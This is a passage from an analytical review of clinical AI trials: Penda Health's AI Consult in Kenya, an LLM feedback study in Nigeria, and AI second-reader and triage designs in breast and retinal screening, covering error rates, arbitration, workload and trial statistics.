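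A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. A treatment plan could score 2 for a medicine that might cause minor harm, or 1 for any antibiotic given without a reason in the notes.

The main results start on 1 March, after officers had a month to get used to the tool. The absolute rates below are approximations calculated from the relative reductions and the study's projected number of errors Penda would avoid each year.

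| Error in | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9–40.5%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0–18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9–24.2%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 12.7% (6.8–18.3%) |

Clinicians using the tool made one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which is a large gain for a tool that covers every kind of complaint. Adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics barely changed the results for diagnosis and treatment, but after the adjustment the result for tests could be due to chance.

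UCSF's *Editor's Pick* warns that the unusually high starting error rates and the non-standard definition of an error may have inflated the gains. Two physicians scoring the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained a diagnostic error (kappa 0.23). Random disagreement of this kind would usually make a real difference harder to detect, so it is not a reason to dismiss the result.

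A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes. By the end of the study, officers with AI Consult typically wrote 600 characters per visit, while the others wrote 490. The share of visits with no record of advice to the patient or a follow-up plan fell from 62.6% to 55.4%, but the notes don't show whether the officers gave more advice or just wrote it down more often.

OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study, selected the physicians who rated the visits and took part in the analysis. Several of its staff are co-authors. The company also advised on the tool's further development, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025).

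### Alerts that officers left standing

At first, officers with AI Consult finished 35–40% of their visits with at least one red alert unresolved, about the same share as colleagues who saw no alerts. OpenAI attributes the lack of difference partly to officers not knowing how important the red alerts were. The tool was also slow at busy times and did not always display its alerts.

Penda then began to coach its staff. Enthusiastic colleagues at each clinic promoted the tool, and managers showed officers how many red alerts they had left unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended in red fell to 20% among officers with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Treatment errors had fallen by only 4.3% in the first month, which could have been due to chance, but fell by 12.7% afterwards. The coaching did not reach everyone, and the officers who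 left the most alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end.

Officers also set off fewer alerts over time. The share of visits in which the model's first check of any category came back red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, while it stayed at 45–50% among those without. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a sign that officers were learning to avoid common mistakes. The officers may also have been learning to write notes that the model was less likely to flag. When another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rated the visits, its ratings showed a 21.5% fall in treatment errors, well above the physicians' figure. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that writing notes for one model may have led to better ratings from the other. Nobody tested how the officers performed after they lost the tool.

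Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven about patients of officers with AI Consult and five about patients of the others. Two of the patients died:

- A young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse saw an officer without the tool. The model had produced several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the officer could not see them.
- An infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen saw an officer who had the tool. The model returned several red alerts recommending oxygen and another look at the child's breathing. This happened early in the first month, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them.

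Penda's reviewers judged that both deaths might have been preventable if the officers had seen and followed the alerts. The reviewers already knew the outcomes, and two cases can't show how often such alerts are right. In three other reports the model missed the problem, which in one case was a drug that was unsafe in early pregnancy.

### The randomised trial: no clear benefit to patients

The 2025 study provides little evidence on whether patients recovered better with AI Consult. When Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose officers had AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered.

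In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) followed patients more closely. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, giving 52 AI Consult and leaving 51 with the ordinary record system. They randomised officers instead of patients because an officer would still remember what they had learned from using the tool when they saw the next patient. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical guidance for the tool, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

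The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after their visits. The main outcome was treatment failure, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians, also unaware of who had the tool, judged each reported failure.

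| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Death or admission to hospital | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 42% | 46% | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% | 0.85 (0.67–1.08) |
| Malnutrition diagnosed in young children assessed for it | 38% | 36% | 0.91 (0.50–1.64) |

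Chance could explain every difference in the table. For treatment failure, the trial's results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Slightly more patients had a treatment failure with the tool (102 against 94), but the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower. The adjustment allows for differences between officers and clinics, and the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the tool group and 401 in the comparison group, while another had 90 and 585. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but that figure is the decrease in adjusted odds.

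The physicians on the expert panel reviewed the notes of 2,000 visits and preferred the work of officers with AI Consult. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. These ratings are the main evidence that the tool improved decisions, but the trial also counted specific decisions about antibiotics and blood pressure and found no improvement.

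The panel attributed none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions recorded during the trial to the tool. The trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### What the check costs

The model's fees were about four US cents per patient in the trial. Patients of officers with AI Consult spent 15 cents less on antibiotics (95% interval 4 to 25 cents), perhaps because officers chose cheaper ones. If that saving is real, it more than covers the fees. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the four cents do not include the costs of the record system, building the tool or coaching.

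Clinicians' extra time could cost far more. In the 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without, and the gap was widest in visits where the model ran many checks. At Penda's roughly 1,000 visits a day, an extra 3.4 minutes per visit would take about 57 hours of clinicians' time a day. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, and visits were only slightly longer when officers had the tool. The two studies may have timed visits differently, or officers may have spent less time on alerts in the trial, which introduced no extra incentives to act on them.

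### Why fewer errors might not mean healthier patients

Most of Penda's patients would have recovered whatever the officer did. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with conditions that clear up by themselves.

Together, the two studies allow a rough estimate of how many treatment failures the tool could prevent. Without AI Consult, about 57% of visits in the first study contained a treatment error, but only 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Even if every failure resulted from an error, at most about one in 28 visits with an error led to a failure. If the errors that the tool prevents are as likely as other errors to cause failures, cutting treatment errors by 13% would cut failures by at most 13%,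 or two to three per 1,000 patients. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a fall of ten per 1,000.

Under the trial's assumptions, a study would need well over 100,000 patients to detect the smaller fall. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told Michigan Public that a conclusive trial would need about 139,000. The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that AI Consult halves treatment failures, but it could easily have missed the benefit expected from the first study.

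Officers also left much of the advice unused. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed 19.5% of the 1,000 in full and 57.3% in part, and ignored 23.2%. The panel often thought that following part of an alert was not enough. It considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases, and since officers ignored only 232 alerts, they had followed at least some of the advice in at least 484 of those cases.

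Pressing officers to follow more alerts would also lead them to follow some bad advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when Penda was using the earlier version of the tool. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these ended up in the final notes. Officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of all visits, so they did not accept everything the model suggested, but they did not filter out the harmful advice well. Penda's own audit of 100 cases from the same version had found no harmful advice. If the true rate were 7.8%, an audit of that size would almost certainly have found some, so either the reviewers used different standards or the tool's advice had changed.

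Spillover between officers probably explains less. Officers in both groups worked at the same clinics, and one respondent to the 2025 survey said that colleagues without the tool were writing better notes too. The trial also began only four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some of its control group may have spent the spring using AI Consult. Both would shrink the difference between the groups. But the panel found clearly better notes among officers with the tool, so spillover can't have removed most of the tool's effect.

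The tool may have improved the notes more than the care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined patients, wrote a care plan, received a language model's feedback and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patients, and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

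The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, as the reviewers in Kenya had. The physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The feedback led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to order more tests for anaemia and urinary infections that came back negative. It did not help them find significantly more of the people who had these conditions.

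The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were barely better than chance at picking the ones that would bring their plan closer to the physician's. Missing information was part of the problem. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms the physician had noted, its feedback improved but still closed only a small part of the gap.

The Nigerian result does not apply directly to Penda. The Nigerian health workers had less clinical training than Kenyan clinical officers, and they knew that a physician would treat the patient regardless of what they wrote. Penda's officers also order medicines through the record, so changing a note can change the prescription, and the lower spending on antibiotics suggests that some of the improvement reached patients. Better prescribing may still not improve measured outcomes. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients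 who received an inappropriate medicine later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients who leave without the antibiotic they expected may be more likely to seek help again, and a trial that counts return visits for unresolved symptoms could record some of them as failures.

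## Software replaces the second reader and humans arbitrate

The checks in Aberdeen and Nairobi added software to work that clinicians were already doing, so they could not save reading time on their own. A screening programme that has two people read every mammogram can instead replace the second reader with software that reads independently, and have human arbiters settle disagreements.

Replacing the second reader with software removes about half of the human reads. It also gives the arbiters many more cases, most of them healthy women whom the software flagged. The benefit to patients depends heavily on how well the arbiters pick out the few women with cancer.

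### Fifty thousand women, read again

Warren and colleagues tested this arrangement on the old mammograms of 50,000 women from two London centres, using software made by Google. The software could not process the mammograms of 4,354 women, and another 44 women had incomplete or conflicting records, which left 45,602.

The centres' records contained the original decisions of both human readers. The study's human arm combined those two decisions. Its AI arm combined the first reader's decision with the software's. Where the local rules called for arbitration, a new pair of readers decided the case. Twenty-two experienced readers worked through 8,732 arbitrations in this way:

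1. The pair looked at the woman's current mammograms and, if she had been screened before, at the previous set.
2. They then saw the earlier opinions. In the human arm, these were both readers' notes. In the AI arm, they were the first reader's notes and a copy of the images with boxes around the areas that the software rated suspicious.
3. They agreed on whether to recall the woman and, if so, drew a box around the area that worried them.

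The arbiters saw the software's boxes but not the scores behind them, so they could not tell a near-certain flag from one that had barely passed the threshold. They always knew when they were judging the software's reading. Only one of the 22 arbiters had used AI before, and their training consisted of a ten-minute video, 100 worked examples and a pilot of 28 cases. Their decisions did not affect the women's care. Google staff co-wrote the paper, although public money funded the study.

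Over 39 months of follow-up, doctors diagnosed cancer in 723 of the women. The original programme had found 352 of these cancers at the screen being studied. Another 136 were interval cancers, and the programme found the remaining 235 at the next round, about three years later. Because the study counts these later cancers, readers who repeated the original programme's decisions exactly would have a sensitivity of only 48.7% (352 of 723).

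### Almost no difference after arbitration

After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%, respectively. The study was designed to test non-inferiority by ruling out that the AI arm was more than five percentage points worse on either measure, and it did so easily. The AI arm's true sensitivity was probably between 0.7 points lower and 3.2 points higher than the human arm's.

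Five points is a lenient margin for specificity, because in a study of this size it would allow more than 2,200 extra false alarms. Warren and colleagues suggest that future studies consider separate margins for the two measures. The lenient margin did not affect the result, since specificity was at least as good with the software.

Having new arbiters judge both arms made the comparison fairer. The original programme had, by definition, recalled all 352 women whose cancers it found. When the new pairs arbitrated the same human opinions, they cleared 26 of those women. If Warren and colleagues had compared the AI arm with the historical record, they would have blamed the software for missed cancers that also occur when both readers are human.

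### The cancers that arbiters dismissed

Comparing the two arms before and after arbitration shows a much larger effect. In the table, "before" means that at least one of the two readers had flagged the woman.

| | Human arm, before | AI arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at that screen (352) | 100% | 99.1% | 92.6% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 32.4% | 5.9% | 8.8% |
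| Cancers found at the next round (235) | 12.8% | 34.0% | 5.5% | 8.1% |
| All cancers (723) | 55.7% | 65.4% | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (44,879) | 91.3% | 88.2% | 96.5% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 473 of the women with cancer and the human arm 403, a difference of 70. The software was useful as a second reader because it flagged cancers that a second human would have missed. After arbitration, the totals were 356 and 347, a difference of nine.

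The arbiters overruled the software in 93 cases where it had recalled a woman who had cancer or would be diagnosed with it within 39 months. The original programme had found 13 of these cancers at that screen. Another 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next round.

Many of these decisions were reasonable given what the arbiters could see. Experts who took no part in the arbitration had recorded the cancer's position for 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of them, the software had correctly flagged the woman but directed the arbiters to the wrong place. It marked only the cancer in 24 women, and the cancer along with other areas in 20 more. The last four women had more than one cancer, and the software marked only one.

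The table's 32.4% and 34.0% therefore overstate how much earlier the software could have led to a diagnosis. On its own, the software flagged 27% of the women with interval cancers but put a box in the right place for only 16%. Some of the other flags may have been right by chance, since it also put at least one box on the images of 7% of healthy women.

False boxes may have made the correct ones less convincing. The 93 overruled cases averaged 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer.

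Earlier mammograms probably mattered too. About three quarters of the 93 women had them, compared with about half of all the women in AI-arm arbitrations. The software analysed only the current images, as Mia did in Aberdeen, so it could not detect whether a suspicious area had changed since the last screen. When earlier images were available, arbiters reported that the images affected their decision slightly more often in the overruled cases (about two thirds) than in the others (60%).

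The arbiters were dissatisfied with the software's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all AI-arm arbitrations. This is weak evidence about why they rejected its flags, because someone who has just rejected a flag will rate it poorly. An end-of-study survey is more informative. Of the 21 readers who replied, 15 "somewhat trusted" the software, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve called it unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications, and 12 mentioned cases with earlier images.

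The arbiters' scepticism was mostly justified. The software flagged healthy women for recall in 3,124 of the arbitrated cases, and the arbiters correctly overruled it in 2,307 of them. Had they upheld all its recalls, they would have caught the 93 cancers but also recalled those 2,307 healthy women. The recall rate would have risen from 3.9% to about 9%, with 26 extra recalls for each extra cancer found, compared with the roughly five recalls per cancer that the AI arm actually had.

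A better approach would be to help arbiters recognise the correct flags. Warren and colleagues suggest that the software should display a confidence level for each box, label the type of lesion and use earlier images. They also suggest telling readers which flags turned out to be cancer. Nobody has yet shown that any of these changes would help arbiters catch the cancers they missed. The possible gain is still worth pursuing, because the software had correctly marked a cancer in 48 of the women whose flags arbiters overruled, or about one in every 1,000 women screened.

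### Fewer reads, more arbitrations

The two centres had different arbitration rules, and the software added far more arbitrations at one than at the other.

| | Centre 1 | Centre 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to arbitration | Disagreements only | Every recall, agreed or not |
| Human reads, human arm | 46,038 | 45,166 |
| Human reads, AI arm | 23,019 | 22,583 |
| Arbitrations, human arm | 891 (3.9%) | 2,558 (11.3%) |
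| Arbitrations, AI arm | 2,158 (9.4%) | 3,125 (13.8%) |
| Increase in arbitrations | 142% | 22% |

The software added 5.5 arbitrations per 100 women at centre 1 and 2.5 at centre 2. With two human readers, centre 1 had few arbitrations because the readers seldom disagreed. The software disagreed with the first reader much more often. Centre 2 already sent every woman whom either reader flagged to arbitration, and its readers flagged more women, probably because they knew that arbiters would review each one. Many of the women the software flagged there would therefore have gone to arbitration anyway.

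Centre 1 benefited from its extra arbitrations, as its recall rate fell from 4.3% to 3.7% while centre 2's barely changed. At centre 1, recalls that both readers agree on skip arbitration. The software and the first reader probably agreed on fewer false alarms than two humans did, so more false alarms reached an arbiter who could reject them.

Across both centres, the software removed 45,602 reads and added 1,834 arbitrations. The break-even weight is therefore about 25.

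Warren and colleagues assume a weight of five and report a 40% saving in reading time. Their own totals give a smaller one:

- **Human arm:** 91,204 reads + (5 × 3,449 arbitrations) = 108,449 units
- **AI arm:** 45,602 reads + (5 × 5,283 arbitrations) = 72,017 units

The saving is 36,432 units, or 34% of the human arm's workload. The paper reports 40%, but its Methods section gives no formula for that figure. The published percentages seem to leave out the human arm's arbitrations. Dividing 36,432 by 91,204, the human arm's total without arbitrations, gives 40%, and the same method reproduces the paper's figures of 36% and 44% for the two centres. The saving falls to about 31% if two human reads are counted for each woman whose images the software could not process.

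The weight of five is also uncertain. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion study of the same software, traces it to British timings published in 2005, when an arbitration took an average of 132 seconds and a single read took 25. If 132 seconds is the length of a session, a pair of arbiters would use twice that much staff time. At Aberdeen, on the other hand, an arbitration takes only about twice as long as a read. The saving in the London study changes with the weight as follows, leaving out the women whom the software could not process:

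| One arbitration takes as long as | Saving in human reading time |
|---|---|
| 2 reads | 43% |
| 5 reads | 34% |
| 10 reads | 22% |
| 25 reads | None |

None of these figures includes the price of the software. Warren and colleagues did not carry out a full cost analysis.

### Why simulated arbitration can mislead

The companion study covered 115,973 women at five British services, including the two in London, but had no new arbiters. It calculated that replacing the second reader with the software would have cut total reading time by 32.1% and increased arbitrations by 60.3%. The calculation includes every arbitration and the women whom the software could not process, so the 32.1% is comparable with the 31% above. The break-even weight is again about 25.

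The two studies report different gains in cancer detection because they counted at different stages. The companion study reports a rise of 17.7% or 20.2%, depending on the arbitration rule, but it could model only how many women with cancer would go on to arbitration or the assessment clinic, not how many the arbiters would then recall. Warren and colleagues counted cancers after arbitration and found the AI arm ahead by less than 3%. Counted before arbitration, as in the companion study, their AI arm was ahead by 17%.

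Other studies do include an arbitration step but simulate the arbiter's decision. Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, using 6,904 retinal photographs from a Seoul hospital. Three retina specialists had separately labelled every photograph without seeing the software's answer. When the software and one specialist disagreed, the researchers used another specialist's existing label as the verdict. This gives the same result as a majority vote among the software and the two specialists.

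This method reduced human reads per photograph from 2.00–2.10 to 1.02–1.11. Accuracy depended on the disease and, for one disease, on which specialists took part. The ranges in the table cover the three possible pairs of specialists.

| Disease | Sensitivity, humans only | Sensitivity, software and two humans | Specificity, software and two humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 97.4% | 95.9–96.8% | At least 99.9% |
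| Retinal vein occlusion | 98.2% | 98.5–99.4% | About 100% |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 84.5% | 84.2–95.0% | 97.8–99.7% |

The differences in sensitivity for the first two diseases could be due to chance. The specialists disagreed most about macular degeneration, which one diagnosed in 17.4% of photographs and another in only 7.8%. The software improved sensitivity only in the two combinations that included the specialist who diagnosed the disease most often. When the two stricter specialists worked with the software, they outvoted more of its correct answers, and the gain disappeared. Breast screening might lose the gain in the same way if the arbiters are stricter than the software.

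Baek and colleagues count an arbitration as a single read, which favours the software for retinal vein occlusion. Two specialists disagreed about that disease in at most 0.3% of photographs, but a specialist and the software disagreed in 7.3%. If one arbitration took as long as five reads, the saving in reading time would be about 32% instead of 46%, and at about 14 reads it would disappear. Some of the authors work for VUNO, which makes the software. However, the specialists' own labels helped to set the correct answers, which probably favoured the human readers.

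An earlier label can be a poor guide to what a real arbiter would do. A specialist labelling a photograph alone sees no box around a suspicious spot and doesn't know that two readers disagree or that one of them is a program. With this information, an arbiter might notice a lesion they had missed the first time, but might also accept a false flag or dismiss a correct one because it came from software. A simulation based on earlier labels may therefore overstate or understate accuracy.

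Arbitration workload is easier to simulate than cancer detection because the number of arbitrations depends only on opinions that the readers have already recorded. Warren and colleagues found increases in arbitration broadly in line with earlier simulations. A service can therefore put reasonable trust in retrospective estimates of how many cases its arbiters will face, but it needs real arbiters to learn how many cancers they will find.

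### Live use in Stockholm and London

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower et al., 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a trial with real arbiters and 55,581 real patients at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and a commercial program each judged every mammogram, and radiologists held a consensus discussion about every woman whom any of the three had flagged. This design let the researchers compare different pairs of readers on the same women.

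One radiologist and the software together found 261 cancers, 4% more than the 250 found by two radiologists (plausible range zero to 9%). The gain was 0.2 cancers per 1,000 women, the same as in the London study after arbitration. This agreement is reassuring because the Swedish trial used different software and its arbiters were deciding on actual patients.

A follow-up by the same group, *Human–AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (2025), suggests that the Swedish arbiters also applied a stricter standard to the software's flags. They recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the software, compared with 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Of the women recalled on the software's flag alone, 22% had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled on a single radiologist's flag. If the arbiters had applied the same standard to both, the cancer rates should have been closer.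 The Aberdeen panel's figures for Mia's alerts were similar, at 4% and 20%.

As in Aberdeen, two people still read every mammogram, so ScreenTrustCAD could not show how a radiologist reads without a human colleague.

The workload estimates can also prove wrong in live use. In the companion study, researchers ran Google's software at 12 London screening sites in the winter of 2023–24, on 9,266 women, without letting it affect their care. They had set its thresholds using images from around 2016. At one of the two services, the software would have recalled 11.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8%. At the other, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers made the thresholds stricter, and the software's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

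Newer mammography machines may explain part of the problem. In the older images, the software recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. If the software had been the second reader, most of the extra recalls would have gone to the arbiters. A service that adopts this design therefore needs to monitor its arbitration rate from the first week and give someone the authority to change the software's recall threshold.

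The make of machine may also affect accuracy. Siemens machines produced only 0.9% of the images used to train Google's software but account for about 16% of the machines in the English programme. In the study by Warren and colleagues, among 35 women with cancer imaged on Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower in the AI arm than in the human arm. With so few women, the difference could be due to chance.

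### The EDITH trial

A much larger trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), began in November 2026. It will cost £10 million and run for about three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It is due to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, which are spread across all four nations of the UK, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026). Women take part unless they opt out.

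The trial's entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three arms of equal size:

- **Standard care:** two humans read each mammogram.
- **Software as second reader:** one human reads the mammogram, and the software then looks for cancers that the reader may have missed.
- **Triage:** the software scores the mammogram first. One human reads it if the score is low and two if it is high, and they can see the software's result. A very high score always sends the case to arbitration.

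Humans arbitrate in all three arms. The trial randomises clinic days instead of individual women, so everyone screened at a centre on a given day is in the same arm. Each centre is randomly assigned one product and runs all three arms, so differences in local arbitration rules can't be mistaken for an effect of the software. However, the same staff will work in every arm, and habits formed in one may carry over to another.

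Two people will read any images the software cannot, but the women concerned will still count towards the arm assigned to their clinic day. The results will therefore reflect what a service would get in practice, unlike those of studies that exclude such women.

The main outcomes are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. The researchers regard one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain, a figure they took from MASAI, a Swedish trial of triage. An arm meets the recall criterion if it adds no more than two recalls per 1,000 women.

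The earlier studies suggest that the second-reader arm will meet the trial's criterion for recalls but not for detection. Both the London study and ScreenTrustCAD found only 0.2 extra cancers per 1,000 women after arbitration. For the arm to reach one extra cancer per 1,000, EDITH's arbiters would have to uphold far more of the software's correct flags, or its products would have to give them better reasons to do so. Finding the same number of cancers with a third less reading time might still appeal to a short-staffed service. The trial will measure workload, arbitration rates, readers' behaviour and costs, so it should be able to show whether the arm saves that time.

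The researchers will do the first main analysis before they know how many interval cancers occurred in each arm. They will do the final analysis after the women have had a second round of screening or more than three years of follow-up. Only then can they tell whether any extra cancers found at screening led to fewer cancers appearing later.

The Royal College of Radiologists supports the trial but has reservations. Its president, Katharine Halliday, warned in *RCR response to the DHSC's announcement of funding for EDITH* that AI "carries major risks" and called for expert clinical oversight and efforts to make the technology acceptable to patients. As recruitment approached, the College cautioned in *Real potential but not a quick fix* that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists to reduce delays for patients. The College estimates that the UK already has 30% fewer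 clinical radiologists than it needs and expects the shortfall to reach 40% by 2028. Even if the second-reader arm succeeds, radiologists will still have to staff the assessment clinics and handle more arbitrations than they do now.

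## Software reads first and decides how many humans look

In triage, software scores each mammogram before any radiologist opens it, and the score determines how many people will read it. This shifts human reading towards the women most likely to have cancer, whereas replacing the second reader with software gives every woman the same amount.

The argument for triage is that cancer is much rarer in mammograms that software scores as low-risk. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study in which software tagged 57% of 461,818 mammograms as probably normal. Radiologists found cancer in about one in 5,800 of the women whose mammograms were tagged this way and in one in 70 of the rest.

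The number of radiologists who read low-scoring exams varied by study. It was still two in PRAIM, one in Sweden's MASAI trial, and zero in the strategy that a recent Spanish trial tested.

### The MASAI trial

Swedish women have a screening appointment every 18 months to two years, or every year if their risk is higher, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to triage. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describe how triage worked:

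1. Transpara, a commercial program, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the images.

The software therefore both allocated the radiologists' effort and gave them a first opinion. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, after two years of follow-up. The detection and workload figures in the table come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises.

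| | Triage | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen-reading workload | 44.2% lower | – |

Triage detected 29% more cancers than double reading (95% interval 9–51%) and used about 56 reads for every 100 under double reading. That reduction is consistent with roughly one woman in ten having a second reader.

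The gain of 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women is seven times the 0.2 per 1,000 that remained after arbitration in London and Stockholm. One possible reason is that radiologists in MASAI saw the software's marks while they were reading, whereas the London arbiters saw them as one side of a disagreement and usually sided with the human. But the trials also used different software and different readers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled MASAI with ScreenTrustCAD and the South Korean AI-STREAM study, but advised against using the pooled figure because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

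### Which part of the design found the cancers

The two groups in MASAI differed in the number of readers and in whether those readers saw the software's score and marks. No group had the marks with two readers for everyone, or triage without the marks, so the trial cannot separate these effects.

Removing the second reader for most women cannot by itself increase cancer detection, so the software's advice must have more than made up for that loss. AI-STREAM supports this, since radiologists reading alone detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 with software support and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls.

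The loss from removing the second reader may also be small. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* applied a similar ten-point score to 949 cancers that pairs of Norwegian readers had detected at screening. Only 69 scored below 10, and 21 of those had been flagged by only one of the two readers. A lone reader chosen at random from each pair would have missed about half of the 21, or 1% of all cancers detected.

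In MASAI, triage probably saved most of the work, and showing readers the score and marks probably led to most of the extra detection. A programme that used the score only to assign readers, without showing it to them, would probably not detect 29% more cancers.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona who was not involved in the trial, pointed out further limits. The trial tested one program on one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists had moderate to high experience. Experience matters more when most women's mammograms have only one reader. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless started using the method, according to Lund University.

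### Non-inferior is not the same as better

The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate. The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20% above the rate with double reading. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

Triage narrowly passed the non-inferiority test. The true interval cancer rate could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher, so triage would have failed with a margin of 15%. In absolute terms, that is between one fewer interval cancer per 1,600 women and one more per 3,200.

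Many accounts of the trial go further. Lund University announced 12% fewer interval cancers, and Miranda Gómez called this a clinically relevant improvement. There were 82 interval cancers with triage and 93 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The counts of large interval cancers (38 against 48) and of more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59) call for the same caution, and Gommers and colleagues present them as descriptive. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is a very good surrogate for deaths from breast cancer. If so, a lower rate would be important, but MASAI has not established that triage lowers it.

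The non-inferiority result may matter more to a programme short of radiologists. It shows that a service can cut its screen reading by 44% without a large rise in cancers that appear between screenings.

The difference in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031), but it is easy to misread. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply about 338 cancers detected at screening with triage and 262 with double reading:

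- **Triage:** 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%
- **Double reading:** 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

If triage had prevented no interval cancers, both groups would have had 93, and its sensitivity would still have been 338 / (338 + 93), or 78.4%. More than two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, whether or not those cancers would have caused problems before the next appointment.

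### Were the extra cancers worth finding?

Triage found about 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance aside, the other 65 or so must be cancers that double reading would have found at a later screen, that would have caused symptoms after the two years of follow-up, or that would never have caused symptoms.

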